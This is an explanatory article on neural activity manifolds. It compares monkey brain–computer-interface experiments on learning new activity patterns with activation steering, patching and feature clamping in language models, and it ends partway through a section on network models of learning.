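# Limits of controlling brains and language models by pushing activity off its natural manifold

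## Activity spaces, manifolds and interventions

A neural network, whether a patch of cortex or a language model, works through the joint activity of many simple units. The units vary together, so the combinations of activity that occur fill only a small, structured part of the space that would be possible if each unit varied independently. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers call that part a manifold, a geometric term for a smooth curve or surface, flat or bent, with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Experimenters can push activity off the manifold by rewarding an animal for producing a new combination, stimulating its neurons directly, or editing the numbers inside a language model while it runs. How far such control can go depends on how the network responds to combinations it never produces by itself.

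### The population state

In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) recorded from the primary motor cortex of two rhesus macaques through a grid of 96 implanted electrodes, of which 85 to 91 gave a usable signal on a given day. They counted the electrical pulses on each usable electrode in successive windows of 45 milliseconds. With 90 usable electrodes, each window yields a list of 90 numbers. This list is a vector, or a point in a space with one axis per electrode, and it represents the population state at that moment. A calibration session gave roughly 1,400 such points.

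The neurons belong to one circuit, so the points do not scatter evenly. Suppose neurons 1 and 3 receive the same input, and neuron 1 suppresses neuron 2 through an inhibitory connection. Neurons 1 and 3 then rise and fall together, while neuron 2 does the opposite. In the extreme case, neuron 3 always matches neuron 1, and neuron 2 always fires at 20 minus that rate. The circuit can produce (10, 10, 10) and (15, 5, 15) but never (15, 15, 5). Neuron 1's rate determines the other two, so the states form a line in three-dimensional space. Real neurons are less tightly coupled, so their states form a long cloud around the line.

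Principal component analysis finds the long directions of such a cloud. The analyst subtracts the average state, finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. The first few directions span a flat subspace that holds most of the variation. *Multiregion neuronal activity* reports that, across many brain areas and tasks, most of the variance in the firing of hundreds of neurons fits into far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

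Principal component analysis treats all variance alike, including the random jitter of a single neuron. Factor analysis separates the two. It models the population state u as

u = Λz + μ + ε

where z is a short list of hidden factors, the matrix Λ gives the weight of each factor on each neuron, μ is the average state, and ε is noise that strikes each neuron independently. Only Λz produces joint variation. Sadtler and colleagues used ten factors, so the columns of Λ span a flat ten-dimensional subspace inside the space of about 90 dimensions. They call this subspace the intrinsic manifold. Ten was a working choice: their day-by-day estimates of the best number ran from 4 to 16 and averaged just under ten.

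A subspace of this kind is an estimate that depends on the recording. In *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016) applied factor analysis to recordings from the visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques. A single pattern, in which the activity of most neurons rose and fell together, accounted for over 60% of the shared variance. The number of detectable dimensions kept growing as the team added neurons, but the leading patterns hardly changed. So the main directions are fairly trustworthy even with a few dozen neurons, but the exact boundary of the subspace is not.

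A flat subspace can also describe a curved set poorly. One number, the angle, specifies a point on a circle, but the smallest flat subspace that contains the circle is a two-dimensional plane. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* proves that, for several standard ways in which neurons encode variables, the number of flat dimensions needed to capture the activity grows at least exponentially with the number of variables encoded.

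Perich and Narain, in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, define a neural manifold as the possible collective states of a population of neurons, given constraints within the circuit, such as its connections, and outside it, such as the current behaviour. An animal repeating one task may visit few states because its circuit can produce no others, or because the task calls for no others. Passive recording cannot distinguish these explanations, so experimenters have to demand activity outside the usual set. Sadtler and colleagues did so with a brain–computer interface, a device that turns recorded activity into the movement of a cursor.

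### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and the model converts the last token's final vector into probabilities for the next token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer uses attention to move information between the vectors of different tokens, then processes each vector separately with a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron.

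Both parts work by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how each part reads the running vector through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back. They call the running vector the residual stream. After any layer it is simply the token's embedding plus the outputs of every layer so far:

h = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of the current layer

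The residual stream vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A language model's population state is this vector at one layer and one token. Since all later layers work from the same running sum, anything an experimenter adds at layer 20 stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

A researcher can read and overwrite every number in a residual stream exactly, whereas an electrode array in cortex samples some 90 units out of a far larger population. The individual numbers also mean less than individual neurons do. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which may involve every coordinate. Many of them work from the linear representation hypothesis,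 which holds that a concept such as politeness or refusal corresponds roughly to one direction in this space. Principal component analysis applies to residual-stream vectors just as it does to spike counts.

### Steering, patching and scaling a feature

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the population state while the model runs:

h′ = h + m·v

Here v is the steering vector and m is the steering strength. The vector is usually computed as a difference of means. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the average activation at one layer over prompts where the model shows the behaviour, minus the average over prompts where it does not.

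In two dimensions, suppose two polite replies give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two rude ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so v = (3, 0). The second coordinate, which might track the length of the reply, has the same average in both sets, so it cancels out. With m = 1, the rude state (1, 1) moves to (4, 1), which is within the polite range on the first coordinate. But the formula places no limit on m, and with m = 5 the same state moves to (16, 1), where the first coordinate is more than three times the largest value in either set.

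When no matched opposites exist, researchers often subtract the average over the whole dataset instead, a variant that *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. Either way, the method assumes that the two sets of activations differ mainly by a shift. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the two sets were clearly separated along v for behaviours that responded well to steering, but overlapped for behaviours that responded poorly.

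Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activation at a chosen place with the saved one. If the model's prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information about the landmark. The patch can cover the entire residual stream at one token or a smaller part, such as the output of one attention head or a single neuron. Patching the entire vector inserts a state that the model did produce, but places it among tokens from a different sentence. A partial patch can combine activity from the two runs into a mixture that no input produces.

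The third kind of intervention scales a learned feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of that year. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rebuilds each activation x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a feature direction, each fᵢ is zero or positive, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises total feature activity, so that only a few features are active at once. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active at any token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature accounts for.

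An experimenter can intervene by clamping one feature to a chosen value c. If the rest of the vector stays the same, this adds (c − fᵢ)·dᵢ to the activation, where fᵢ is the feature's original value and dᵢ is its direction. Clamping is therefore a form of steering in which the size of the push depends on how active the feature already was. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they clamped a feature for programming errors to three times its maximum, the model reported an error in a correct program.

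### Three meanings of "off-manifold"

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions like these often push the population state away from any state that ordinary text produces. Researchers call such states off-manifold, but the term covers three different situations, and a network might react differently to each.

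In a hypothetical three-dimensional space, every natural state lies on the circle of radius 1 in the horizontal plane. The states are unevenly spread, with only one in a thousand falling near (−1, 0, 0).

| Point | Share of squared length outside the plane | Distance to the circle | Density of natural states |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0.5) | 20% | 0.5 | none |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.29 | none |
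| (−1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | low |

The point (1, 0, 0.5) lies outside the flat subspace. Its squared length is 1.25, and the vertical part contributes 0.25, or one fifth. With real data, one subtracts the average state before computing this share. In the monkey experiments, "off-manifold" means outside a flat subspace, because the intrinsic manifold is defined as one.

The point (0.5, 0.5, 0) is halfway between two natural states, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). It lies in the plane, so it would pass a test for the flat subspace. But it is 0.71 from the centre, which puts it 0.29 from the nearest point on the circle. Language models also have natural states that lie along a closed curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They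 averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. The days lay in order around a loop, and a straight path from one day to another can cut across its interior. Measuring the distance to such a curve requires fitting the curve first, which is practical for weekdays but much harder for the full range of text.

The point (−1, 0, 0) is on the circle, and the network does sometimes produce it, though rarely. Only a measure of density picks it out. Estimating density directly in thousands of dimensions would take an impractical number of samples, so researchers often use the Mahalanobis distance instead:

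D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where μ is the mean of the natural states and Σ is their covariance matrix. It measures how far x is from the mean in units of the natural spread in each direction. If activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, independently of each other, a step of 0.5 from the mean counts as 0.5 along the first and as 5 along the second. When the cloud of states is an ellipsoid, all points at the same Mahalanobis distance have the same density, which is the assumption that *Genesis Steering* (2026) makes explicit. Vogels and colleagues turn the distance into a cut-off: an activation counts as in-distribution if it is no farther out than 95% of the activations that naturally accompany the behaviour.

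The assumption fails badly for curved sets. If the natural states are spread evenly around the circle, their mean is the centre. Within the plane, every natural state then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.41, the midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a distance of 1, and the empty centre has a distance of 0, which would make it the most typical state. The measure as Vogels and colleagues apply it can also miss part of a push. They first reduce the activations with principal component analysis, which is sensible when data are scarce, but the score then excludes any part of the push outside the retained dimensions. An intervention can therefore pass one test of naturalness and fail another, so a report that activity "stayed on the manifold" means little unless it specifies the test.

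For language models, the broader term *activation manifold* refers to the set, possibly curved, near which activations from ordinary text lie at a given layer. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set such that, for inputs the model handles stably, the activation falls within a small distance ε of it with probability at least 1 − δ. This definition doesn't specify the set's shape, and it allows a few natural activations to lie farther away.

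### Coherent change, absorption or breakdown

An intervention on the population state can have one of three outcomes. One is a coherent change in behaviour, as when Claude described itself as a bridge. Xu and colleagues separate preference, the model's leaning towards the steered concept, from utility, its ability to give a coherent answer that fits the task. Asked for a short restaurant review, a model steered towards praise should write a readable review that praises the food. If the output breaks down instead, it may resemble their example "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##", which contains a positive word but is not a readable review.

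A push may also hardly change the network's output. In the simplest case, the push lies in a null space, the set of directions in which activity can change without changing the input to the next stage. If the next layer uses only the first two coordinates, then (1, 0, 0.5) has the same effect on it as (1, 0, 0), so a push from the second point to the first leaves the plane but has no effect. Moving from (1, 0, 0) to the midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 0) would change the layer's input while staying in the plane.

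Distance from the natural set therefore cannot predict the outcome by itself. The model still wrote sentences when researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its observed maximum. The outcome also depends on the direction of the push and on how later stages of the network process it. It is still unknown which combinations of direction and later processing lead to control, absorption or breakdown.

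## Which activity patterns monkeys can learn to produce

A brain–computer interface (BCI) lets an experimenter require a pattern of neural activity without stimulating the neurons, because the implanted electrodes only record. The experimenter writes the decoder, the rule that turns recorded activity into cursor movement, and can replace it mid-session so that the old patterns no longer bring the cursor to its target. Any new pattern has to come from the monkey's own brain, in response to the cursor on the screen and the reward for hitting the target.

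The decoder also makes the results easier to interpret than those of an ordinary movement task. Nobody knows exactly how much each neuron in motor cortex contributes to an arm reach, but in a BCI the experimenter sets the contribution of every recorded neuron. The experimenter can therefore calculate which patterns would succeed before the animal tries any of them.

### Two ways to scramble a decoder

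In Sadtler and colleagues' task, a monkey had 7.5 seconds to steer a cursor from the centre of a screen to a target at one of eight positions around it. It got a drop of juice if it succeeded and had to wait 1.5 seconds if it missed. Each day began with a decoder fitted to the monkey's natural activity. Both monkeys could use this decoder from the outset, hitting nearly every target in about a second.

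This decoder had two stages. The first turned the pulse counts into the values of the ten factors that span the intrinsic manifold. The second turned the factor values into a horizontal and a vertical velocity with a Kalman filter, a standard method for making smooth estimates from noisy measurements. Together they amount to

xₜ = M₁xₜ₋₁ + M₂uₜ

where xₜ is the cursor's velocity, uₜ is the list of pulse counts, M₁ carries over most of the previous velocity, and M₂ sets how the current activity pushes the cursor. The team changed only M₂, in one of two ways. In a within-manifold change, they shuffled the ten factors before the second stage. In an outside-manifold change, they shuffled the neurons before the first.

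An example with four imaginary neurons shows why this matters. Each neuron's activity is measured relative to its average rate. Neurons 1 and 2 always have equal activity, as do neurons 3 and 4, so every natural state has the form (a, a, b, b). The original decoder averages the first pair to get the rightward velocity and the second pair to get the upward velocity. To move right at speed 1, the animal produces (1, 1, 0, 0).

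A within-manifold change swaps the two factors, so the second pair of neurons now drives the cursor right. To move right, the animal needs (0, 0, 1, 1), which it already produces whenever it wants to move up. An outside-manifold change swaps neurons 2 and 3 instead, so the rightward velocity becomes the average of neurons 1 and 3, and the upward velocity the average of neurons 2 and 4. Any natural state (a, a, b, b) then gives the same velocity in both directions, and the cursor can only move along a diagonal. To move straight right, the animal would need a state such as (1, 0, 1, 0), in which the two neurons in each pair have different activity. The circuit never produces that state, even though it differs from the original (1, 1, 0, 0) in only two neurons, while the within-manifold solution differs in all four.

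The decoder changes used in the experiment were milder. Shuffling ten factors gives 3,628,800 possibilities, and shuffling 90 neurons gives more than 10¹⁰⁰. Sadtler and colleagues calculated how the monkey's existing activity would move the cursor under many candidate shuffles, and picked one that sent it off course by a moderate angle, typically between 20 and 44 degrees. The monkeys therefore kept some control from the start. The team also rescaled the counts and the factors beforehand, so that success would require new combinations of activity but no single neuron would have to fire outside its observed range.

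### How much the monkeys learned in a session

After 250 to 400 trials with the original decoder, the monkey worked with the changed one for 400 to 600 trials, with no signal to mark the switch. Sadtler and colleagues scored the recovery in blocks of 50 trials. They described performance P in each block by two numbers, the success rate and the time taken to reach the target, each put on a standard scale. If B is the average performance with the original decoder and P₁ is performance in the first block after the switch, the amount of learning by block j is

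(Pⱼ − P₁) · (B − P₁) / ‖B − P₁‖²

The amount of learning is the share of the initial loss that the monkey regained. Suppose performance starts at (1, −1), where the second number is a time and lower is better, and falls to (−3, 2) after the switch. The loss is the vector (4, −3), with squared length 25. If a later block reaches (−1, 1), the gain is (2, −1), and the amount of learning is (8 + 3)/25 = 0.44. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means full recovery. Each session's score came from its best block, so chance fluctuations raise scores somewhat for both kinds of decoder change.

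The two monkeys, J and L, both learned significantly more after within-manifold changes:

| | Monkey J | Monkey L |
|---|---|---|
| Within-manifold sessions analysed | 28 | 14 |
| Outside-manifold sessions analysed | 39 | 15 |
| Difference in amount of learning | p < 10⁻⁶ | p < 10⁻³ |
| Difference in success-rate gain alone | p < 10⁻³ | p = 0.088 |
| Difference in speed gain alone | p < 10⁻⁴ | p = 0.0014 |
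| Difference in after-effect | p < 10⁻³ | not significant |

The counts exclude sessions in which the monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the new decoder. The paper's methods section implies that monkey L had 14 outside-manifold sessions and the figures show 15, but the difference is too small to matter.

The last row of the table shows the after-effects of restoring the original decoder. An animal that has adapted to new conditions usually performs badly for a while when the old ones return, because it is still compensating for the change. Monkey J showed a larger after-effect following within-manifold changes than outside-manifold ones, while monkey L showed only a trend in the same direction. Neither animal got better at learning new decoders over the weeks and months of the study, and the difference in learning between the two kinds of change was present from the earliest sessions.

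Sadtler and colleagues examined five other possible reasons why outside-manifold decoders were harder to learn. Three were that these decoders hurt performance more at first, that their reading directions lay farther from the original ones, and that individual neurons had to change their preferred direction, the direction of movement for which they fire most, by a larger angle. Within-manifold and outside-manifold decoders did not differ significantly on any of these measures in either monkey (all p-values were at least 0.11). Hand movements could not explain the difference either, because the monkeys barely moved their hands with any decoder.

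The remaining concern was that the monkeys might have failed to learn outside-manifold changes because they had a larger space to search for a solution. For monkey J, an outside-manifold change shuffled 39 neurons on average, so a solution could lie anywhere in a space of about 39 dimensions, compared with ten for a within-manifold change. For monkey L, the team therefore sorted the neurons into groups and shuffled ten groups as blocks, which left as many possible outside-manifold changes as within-manifold ones. The gap in learning persisted, but this important control was run in only one animal.

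The monkeys readily learned a few of the decoders classed as outside-manifold. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that their ten-dimensional estimate of the manifold was too small, so some patterns they classed as new were natural ones the calibration had missed. Such errors would shrink the measured difference between the two groups of decoders, so the true difference may be larger. Learning also varied within each group for reasons unrelated to the manifold. Monkey J learned more in sessions where the initial performance loss was large, while monkey L learned less from outside-manifold decoders that impaired its performance more. The team speculates that difficulty motivated monkey J and frustrated monkey L.

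### Reassociation

The fact that a monkey regains control within the manifold does not show how its neural activity changed. The flat subspace contains many states that the monkey does not normally produce but could learn to. The same laboratories studied this question in 2018 using 48 within-manifold sessions from three macaques, J and L from the first study and a third called N. In one session, success fell from 100% to 18% when the decoder changed, and successful trials slowed from an average of 0.88 seconds to 3.73 seconds. After learning, success returned to 100%, but trials still took an average of 1.88 seconds. The researchers wanted to know why the monkey did not regain its original speed.

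The researchers compared three main strategies, which a two-factor example can illustrate. Suppose factor a naturally ranges from −2 to 2 and factor b from −1 to 1. The original decoder sets the rightward velocity to 2a + b, so the fastest natural rightward movement is 5. The new decoder sets the velocity to a + 2b, which lowers that maximum to 4.

Under *realignment*, the animal produces whatever patterns work best with the new decoder. Factor b now has the stronger effect on the cursor, so the animal widens b's range. If b reached 2, the top speed would rise to 6. Under *rescaling*, the animal restores each factor's old influence on the cursor. It doubles the range of a, whose weight has halved, and halves the range of b, whose weight has doubled, so the top speed returns to 5.

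Under *reassociation*, neither range changes. The animal keeps its old set of patterns but uses them for different movements. The state a = −1, b = 1 used to move the cursor left at speed 1 and now moves it right at speed 1, so the animal produces it when it wants to move the cursor right. The top speed stays at 4, however well the animal learns.

To make predictions, the researchers calculated the best performance each strategy allowed in each session. The predicted patterns had to stay within the intrinsic manifold and each neuron's limits, and include a realistic amount of noise. The researchers then measured how far the real patterns after learning were from their nearest neighbours among the patterns before learning, and divided this distance by the natural spread of the earlier patterns. A value near zero means the repertoire was preserved, and a positive value means it had shifted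 or grown.

The measured values did not differ significantly from the prediction of reassociation (p = 0.55, over eight movement directions in each of 48 sessions), but they did differ significantly from the predictions of realignment and rescaling (p < 10⁻¹⁰ for each). The variance of individual factors was also consistent with reassociation but not with the other two hypotheses. Realignment predicts that a factor becomes more variable when the new decoder gives it more weight, and rescaling predicts that it becomes less variable, but the recordings showed neither trend.

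Reassociation also explained why the monkeys recovered only partially. It predicted times for reaching a target that did not differ significantly from the real ones (p = 0.46), whereas realignment predicted much faster movements than the monkeys achieved. The monkeys apparently did about as well as their existing activity patterns allowed.

A weak form of realignment was harder to rule out. If the patterns for each direction had drifted only about 15% of the way towards the ideal ones, the monkeys would have performed just as well as they did, and the overall repertoire would have changed too little to notice. But the patterns for each direction had moved much more than such a drift would produce, and many had previously been used for other directions. This also counts against the idea that the monkeys pruned their old patterns, keeping for each direction only those that still worked, since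 pruning would have shrunk each direction's set.

Some realignment may also have occurred. The monkeys tended to learn slightly more in sessions where their activity spread slightly more along the directions that the new decoder read. But they did not depart further from the repertoire when they had a stronger incentive to leave it, so lack of motivation is a poor explanation for its stability.

These results show that a state can lie inside the flat subspace and still be out of a monkey's reach in an hours-long session, because the animal's natural states fill only part of that subspace. Checking only whether a pattern is a combination of the ten factors would not reveal this second limit.

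### Changes that are not new skills

Population activity can also shift after a decoder change without the monkey having learned the new task. Hennig, Oby and colleagues (2021), in *Learning is shaped by abrupt changes in neural engagement*, identified the directions along which motor-cortex activity fluctuated most. Activity along these directions changed abruptly after various events, including a brief pause in the task and the introduction of a new decoder. From trial to trial, it also varied with the monkey's pupil size, a common indicator of arousal. A jump in activity just after a switch may therefore reflect arousal, and a researcher who compared only the activity before and after could mistake it for learning.

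Learning can also change neural activity without changing how the cursor moves. The decoder turns ten factor values into two velocities, so even inside the manifold, activity can vary along eight dimensions (the decoder's null space) without affecting the cursor. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) had monkeys learn a new decoder and then return to the familiar one. The monkeys' activity remained better suited to the new decoder than it had been before they learned it, yet they controlled the cursor with the familiar decoder as well as before. The researchers call this lasting change a memory trace.

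That finding weakens one piece of the 2014 evidence. Sadtler and colleagues took the small after-effects of outside-manifold sessions as a sign that the monkeys had learned little. But if lasting changes in activity can leave performance unharmed, a small after-effect does not prove that little changed. The direct measure, how well the monkeys controlled the cursor with the new decoder, is unaffected.

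### What a week of practice adds

Sadtler and colleagues suspected that the limit was partly due to a lack of time. They proposed that within-manifold learning uses the fast mechanisms that let people adapt to, for example, a new computer mouse, while outside-manifold learning is like learning a skill and might take several days with the same decoder. Emily Oby, Aaron Batista, Byron Yu, Steven Chase and colleagues tested this in a 2019 study.

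The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* describes an experiment in which researchers recorded about 90 neural units in the arm region of the motor cortex of rhesus monkeys. They began with a decoder that suited the animal's natural activity and needed no learning, then switched to one that required patterns the animal did not have. Learning to use it took several sessions and a bit of coaching. Batista reports that after a week the monkey could control the cursor and new patterns had appeared in its activity. In their own summary, reproduced in MindBlog's *Re-skilling the brain* (2019), the researchers also report that the new patterns emerged over several days.

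The patent application *Method of Incremental Training to Create New Patterns of Physiological Control Signals* (2021) describes one form of such coaching. The trainer starts with a decoder inside the intrinsic manifold and changes it in small steps toward a final decoder that requires a pattern outside it. With the four imaginary neurons, the first step might reward activity in which neuron 2 fires only slightly less than neuron 1, and later steps would widen the gap. At each step, the animal has a fair chance of coming close to the rewarded pattern through the ordinary variation in its activity, so it gets useful feedback, whereas a sudden switch to the final decoder might give it almost none.

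The team also argued that the new patterns caused the new skill. This is hard to establish in most studies of learning, because the brain changes in many places at once and no one can trace which change improved the behaviour. In a BCI, only the recorded neurons move the cursor, through a decoder that the experimenters control. They could tell in advance that the monkey's old patterns, passed through the new decoder, would not produce the skilled movements. When the monkey did produce those movements, it had to be using patterns outside the old set.

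The edge of the manifold therefore separates patterns a monkey can learn in an hour or two from those that take days, rather than setting a permanent limit on what the cortex can produce. It is less certain how much of this difference is due to time, because the later study gave the animals both more time and step-by-step training. Monkeys might have learned some of the 2014 decoders in a single day with that training, or they might have learned little in a week without it.

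It is also unclear what changed in the brain. Chase thinks extended practice builds new connections between neurons, which make the new patterns possible. That fits the slow time course, but the electrodes recorded firing, so they could not show whether new connections had formed. Reassociation, by contrast, would need only a change in the signals arriving at the motor cortex, not in the local wiring.

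### Running a sequence backwards

All the experiments so far examined which states the monkeys could produce. But a circuit might be able to produce a sequence of states in one order and not in another. Batista, Yu and their colleagues tested this in work published in 2025.

Time reversal is a good test because it changes the order of population states without changing the states themselves. Suppose a movement normally takes the population through states A, B, C and D. Each state in the reversed sequence, D, C, B and A, still passes any test based on the flat subspace, the distance to the natural set or the density of natural states. If the animal can't produce that sequence, the problem must lie in the transitions between states.

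Reversing a circuit's activity could require large outside inputs. In a hypothetical circuit, the state moves counterclockwise around a circle of radius 1, advancing 30 degrees at each time step. Without outside input, it would go from 30 degrees to 60 degrees. To run in reverse, it would have to go to 0 degrees instead. The points at 60 and 0 degrees are a distance of 1 apart, so the input would have to shift the state by the full radius of the circle at every step. Holding the state still would take a shift about half as large.

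Carnegie Mellon University reports that the monkeys could not run through a natural sequence of neural activity in reverse, even when they were given visual feedback showing them how to break out of the natural order and were offered a reward for doing so. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural population activity is a one way highway* presents the result as empirical evidence for an assumption behind many models of the brain, that neural circuits confine activity to specific sequences.

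In the 2014 experiment, a monkey had to discover a working pattern from the motion of the cursor, and it could have failed because it never came across one. In this experiment, the animals already produced every state involved, and the feedback showed them how their activity departed from the requested order. Their failure is therefore much less likely to be due to a fruitless search for unfamiliar patterns, and more likely to be due to a constraint in the circuit.

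In a commentary on the work, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) writes that the temporal patterns of population activity cannot change rapidly, and suggests that they may both reflect and limit how the brain computes. This does not rule out slower change. Monkeys that failed to leave the manifold within hours managed it after a week of coached practice, and they might also learn to produce reversed sequences with more time. If so, the order of states would be another limit that training can shift, but only on a longer time scale.

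The result also implies that whether a state is natural depends on the states before it. A pattern of activity can be ordinary on its own but unnatural at a given point in a sequence, if the preceding states would never have led to it. Checking that each state resembles a natural one is therefore not enough to show that the whole sequence is natural.

### Demanding a pattern without imposing it

In all these experiments, the researchers changed the decoder, the feedback or the reward, but did not directly manipulate neural activity. A monkey's failure therefore shows that its brain did not generate the required pattern under those conditions, not what the motor cortex would do if forced into that pattern. The pattern might fade at once, persist and disrupt later activity, or drive the muscles in an unfamiliar way. Only direct stimulation of the neurons can distinguish these possibilities.

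The evidence is also narrow. The central 2014 comparison used two male macaques, and the reassociation study added one more, so the two results partly share their data. All the recordings come from the arm region of the primary motor cortex and from one group of collaborating laboratories in Pittsburgh. Sensory or frontal areas might have looser or tighter limits. The many sessions per animal make the statistics within each monkey strong but provide little information about how much monkeys differ. Monkeys J and L already differed in their after-effects and in their response to difficult decoders.

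The estimate of the manifold is based on equally narrow data. Sadtler and colleagues fitted a new flat subspace each day from about 80 trials of a single simple task, in which the monkey steered a cursor or watched one move. They acknowledge that a richer task might have revealed more patterns. A pattern that counted as outside the manifold in the laboratory could be one the same monkey produces when it climbs or peels fruit.

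## Why a circuit makes some patterns hard to produce

Monkeys take longer to learn patterns outside the intrinsic manifold, but recordings of neural firing do not show which connections or inputs are responsible. Researchers have therefore built artificial networks in which they can hold one possible cause fixed and vary another. Some attribute the difficulty to the connections inside motor cortex, others to the error signal that guides changes to those connections, and others to the inputs from other brain areas.

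### Rewiring the circuit

Wärnberg and Kumar (2019), in *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, assumed that a circuit's own connections confine its activity to the manifold. They simulated networks of N spiking neurons that sustain a small number D of hidden variables, which play the role of the factors in the monkey experiments. A matrix Φ reads these variables from the neurons' activity, and a matrix K feeds them back to the neurons. Together they define the connections:

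W = KΦ

The D columns of K are approximately the patterns that span the manifold. A variable is best read through the pattern it produces, so Φ is approximately Kᵀ, and W is approximately KKᵀ.

To rearrange activity within the manifold, the circuit only has to recombine the columns of K. K becomes KQ, where Q is a D × D rotation or reordering, and the connections become

(KQ)(KQ)ᵀ = KQQᵀKᵀ = KKᵀ = W

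because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The connections hardly change. To leave the manifold, the circuit has to give individual neurons new roles. K becomes PK, where P is an N × N rotation or reordering, and the connections become PWPᵀ, which is generally very different from W.

For the four imaginary neurons with natural states (a, a, b, b), the columns of K are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), scaled to length 1. W then links neuron 1 with neuron 2, neuron 3 with neuron 4, and every neuron with itself, all at strength 0.5. Swapping the two columns doesn't change W. To make (1, 0, 1, 0) a natural state, the circuit would have to cut the links within both pairs and build new ones between neurons 1 and 3 and between neurons 2 and 4. Without those changes, W turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is back on the manifold.

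Wärnberg and Kumar confirmed the derivation in networks of 1,000 neurons built by three methods. Old and new connection strengths were highly correlated after a within-manifold change and almost uncorrelated after an outside-manifold one. They then built a more realistic network of 5,000 sparsely connected neurons, 80% of them excitatory, and tried 23 rearrangements of each kind. The within-manifold rearrangements again preserved the connections better (p = 6.1 × 10⁻⁷). The outside-manifold ones changed the connections about as much as switching to an unrelated manifold would have (p = 0.12 for the difference).

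The argument uses the size of the change to the connections to estimate how hard it is to learn, but the simulations did not model how an animal would discover that change. The within-manifold advantage also disappears if the circuit's own dynamics make the hidden variables oscillate fast, although those in motor cortex seem to oscillate slowly, at about one cycle per second. Merely reordering the variables may not require changing the connections. Wärnberg and Kumar acknowledge that in their simplest networks, which just hold the variables steady, only the inputs would differ. But in the 5,000-neuron network, where the variables oscillate at different speeds, changing the local connections was enough to reorder them.

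### Learning which neurons to correct

Feulner and Clopath (2021), in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, found that rewiring a network does not always make patterns on the manifold easier to learn than patterns off it. They trained networks of 800 units to steer a cursor towards six targets, changed the decoder, and retrained the connections between the units for 80 trials, using a procedure that gave every unit a correct error signal. Across 20 networks, the units learned on-manifold and off-manifold decoders equally well, and the connections changed by similar amounts.

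The two teams represented the decoder change differently. Wärnberg and Kumar altered K, which changes the circuit's connections before any relearning begins. Feulner and Clopath left the connections alone and required new cursor movements, as the monkey experiments did. When they reran the earlier simulation this way, both kinds of change needed only small adjustments. Their networks also performed well when their activity overlapped only partly with the directions the new decoder read. A circuit therefore seems to need extensive rewiring if it has to replace all its activity patterns, but much less if it only has to produce enough of a new pattern to move a cursor.

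The initial loss of cursor speed doesn't explain the difference in learning either. An outside-manifold decoder reads directions in which activity varies little, and in these networks it cut cursor speeds to about a tenth. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* also reports larger errors after an abrupt outside-manifold change, whether or not the network's activity was confined to the manifold. But when Feulner and Clopath rescaled the decoders to restore speed, their networks still learned to use both within- and outside-manifold decoders.

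The two kinds differed once the error signal was imperfect. A cursor error has two components, horizontal and vertical, but a network that adjusts its connections needs an error for every neuron. Feulner and Clopath convert the cursor error into neuron errors with a matrix of feedback weights. The ideal matrix is the pseudo-inverse of the decoder, which gives the smallest change in activity that would correct the cursor. An animal doesn't know the decoder, so it has to estimate these weights from experience. In the model, the network estimates them with a regression that measures how each unit's activity varies with the cursor's velocity.

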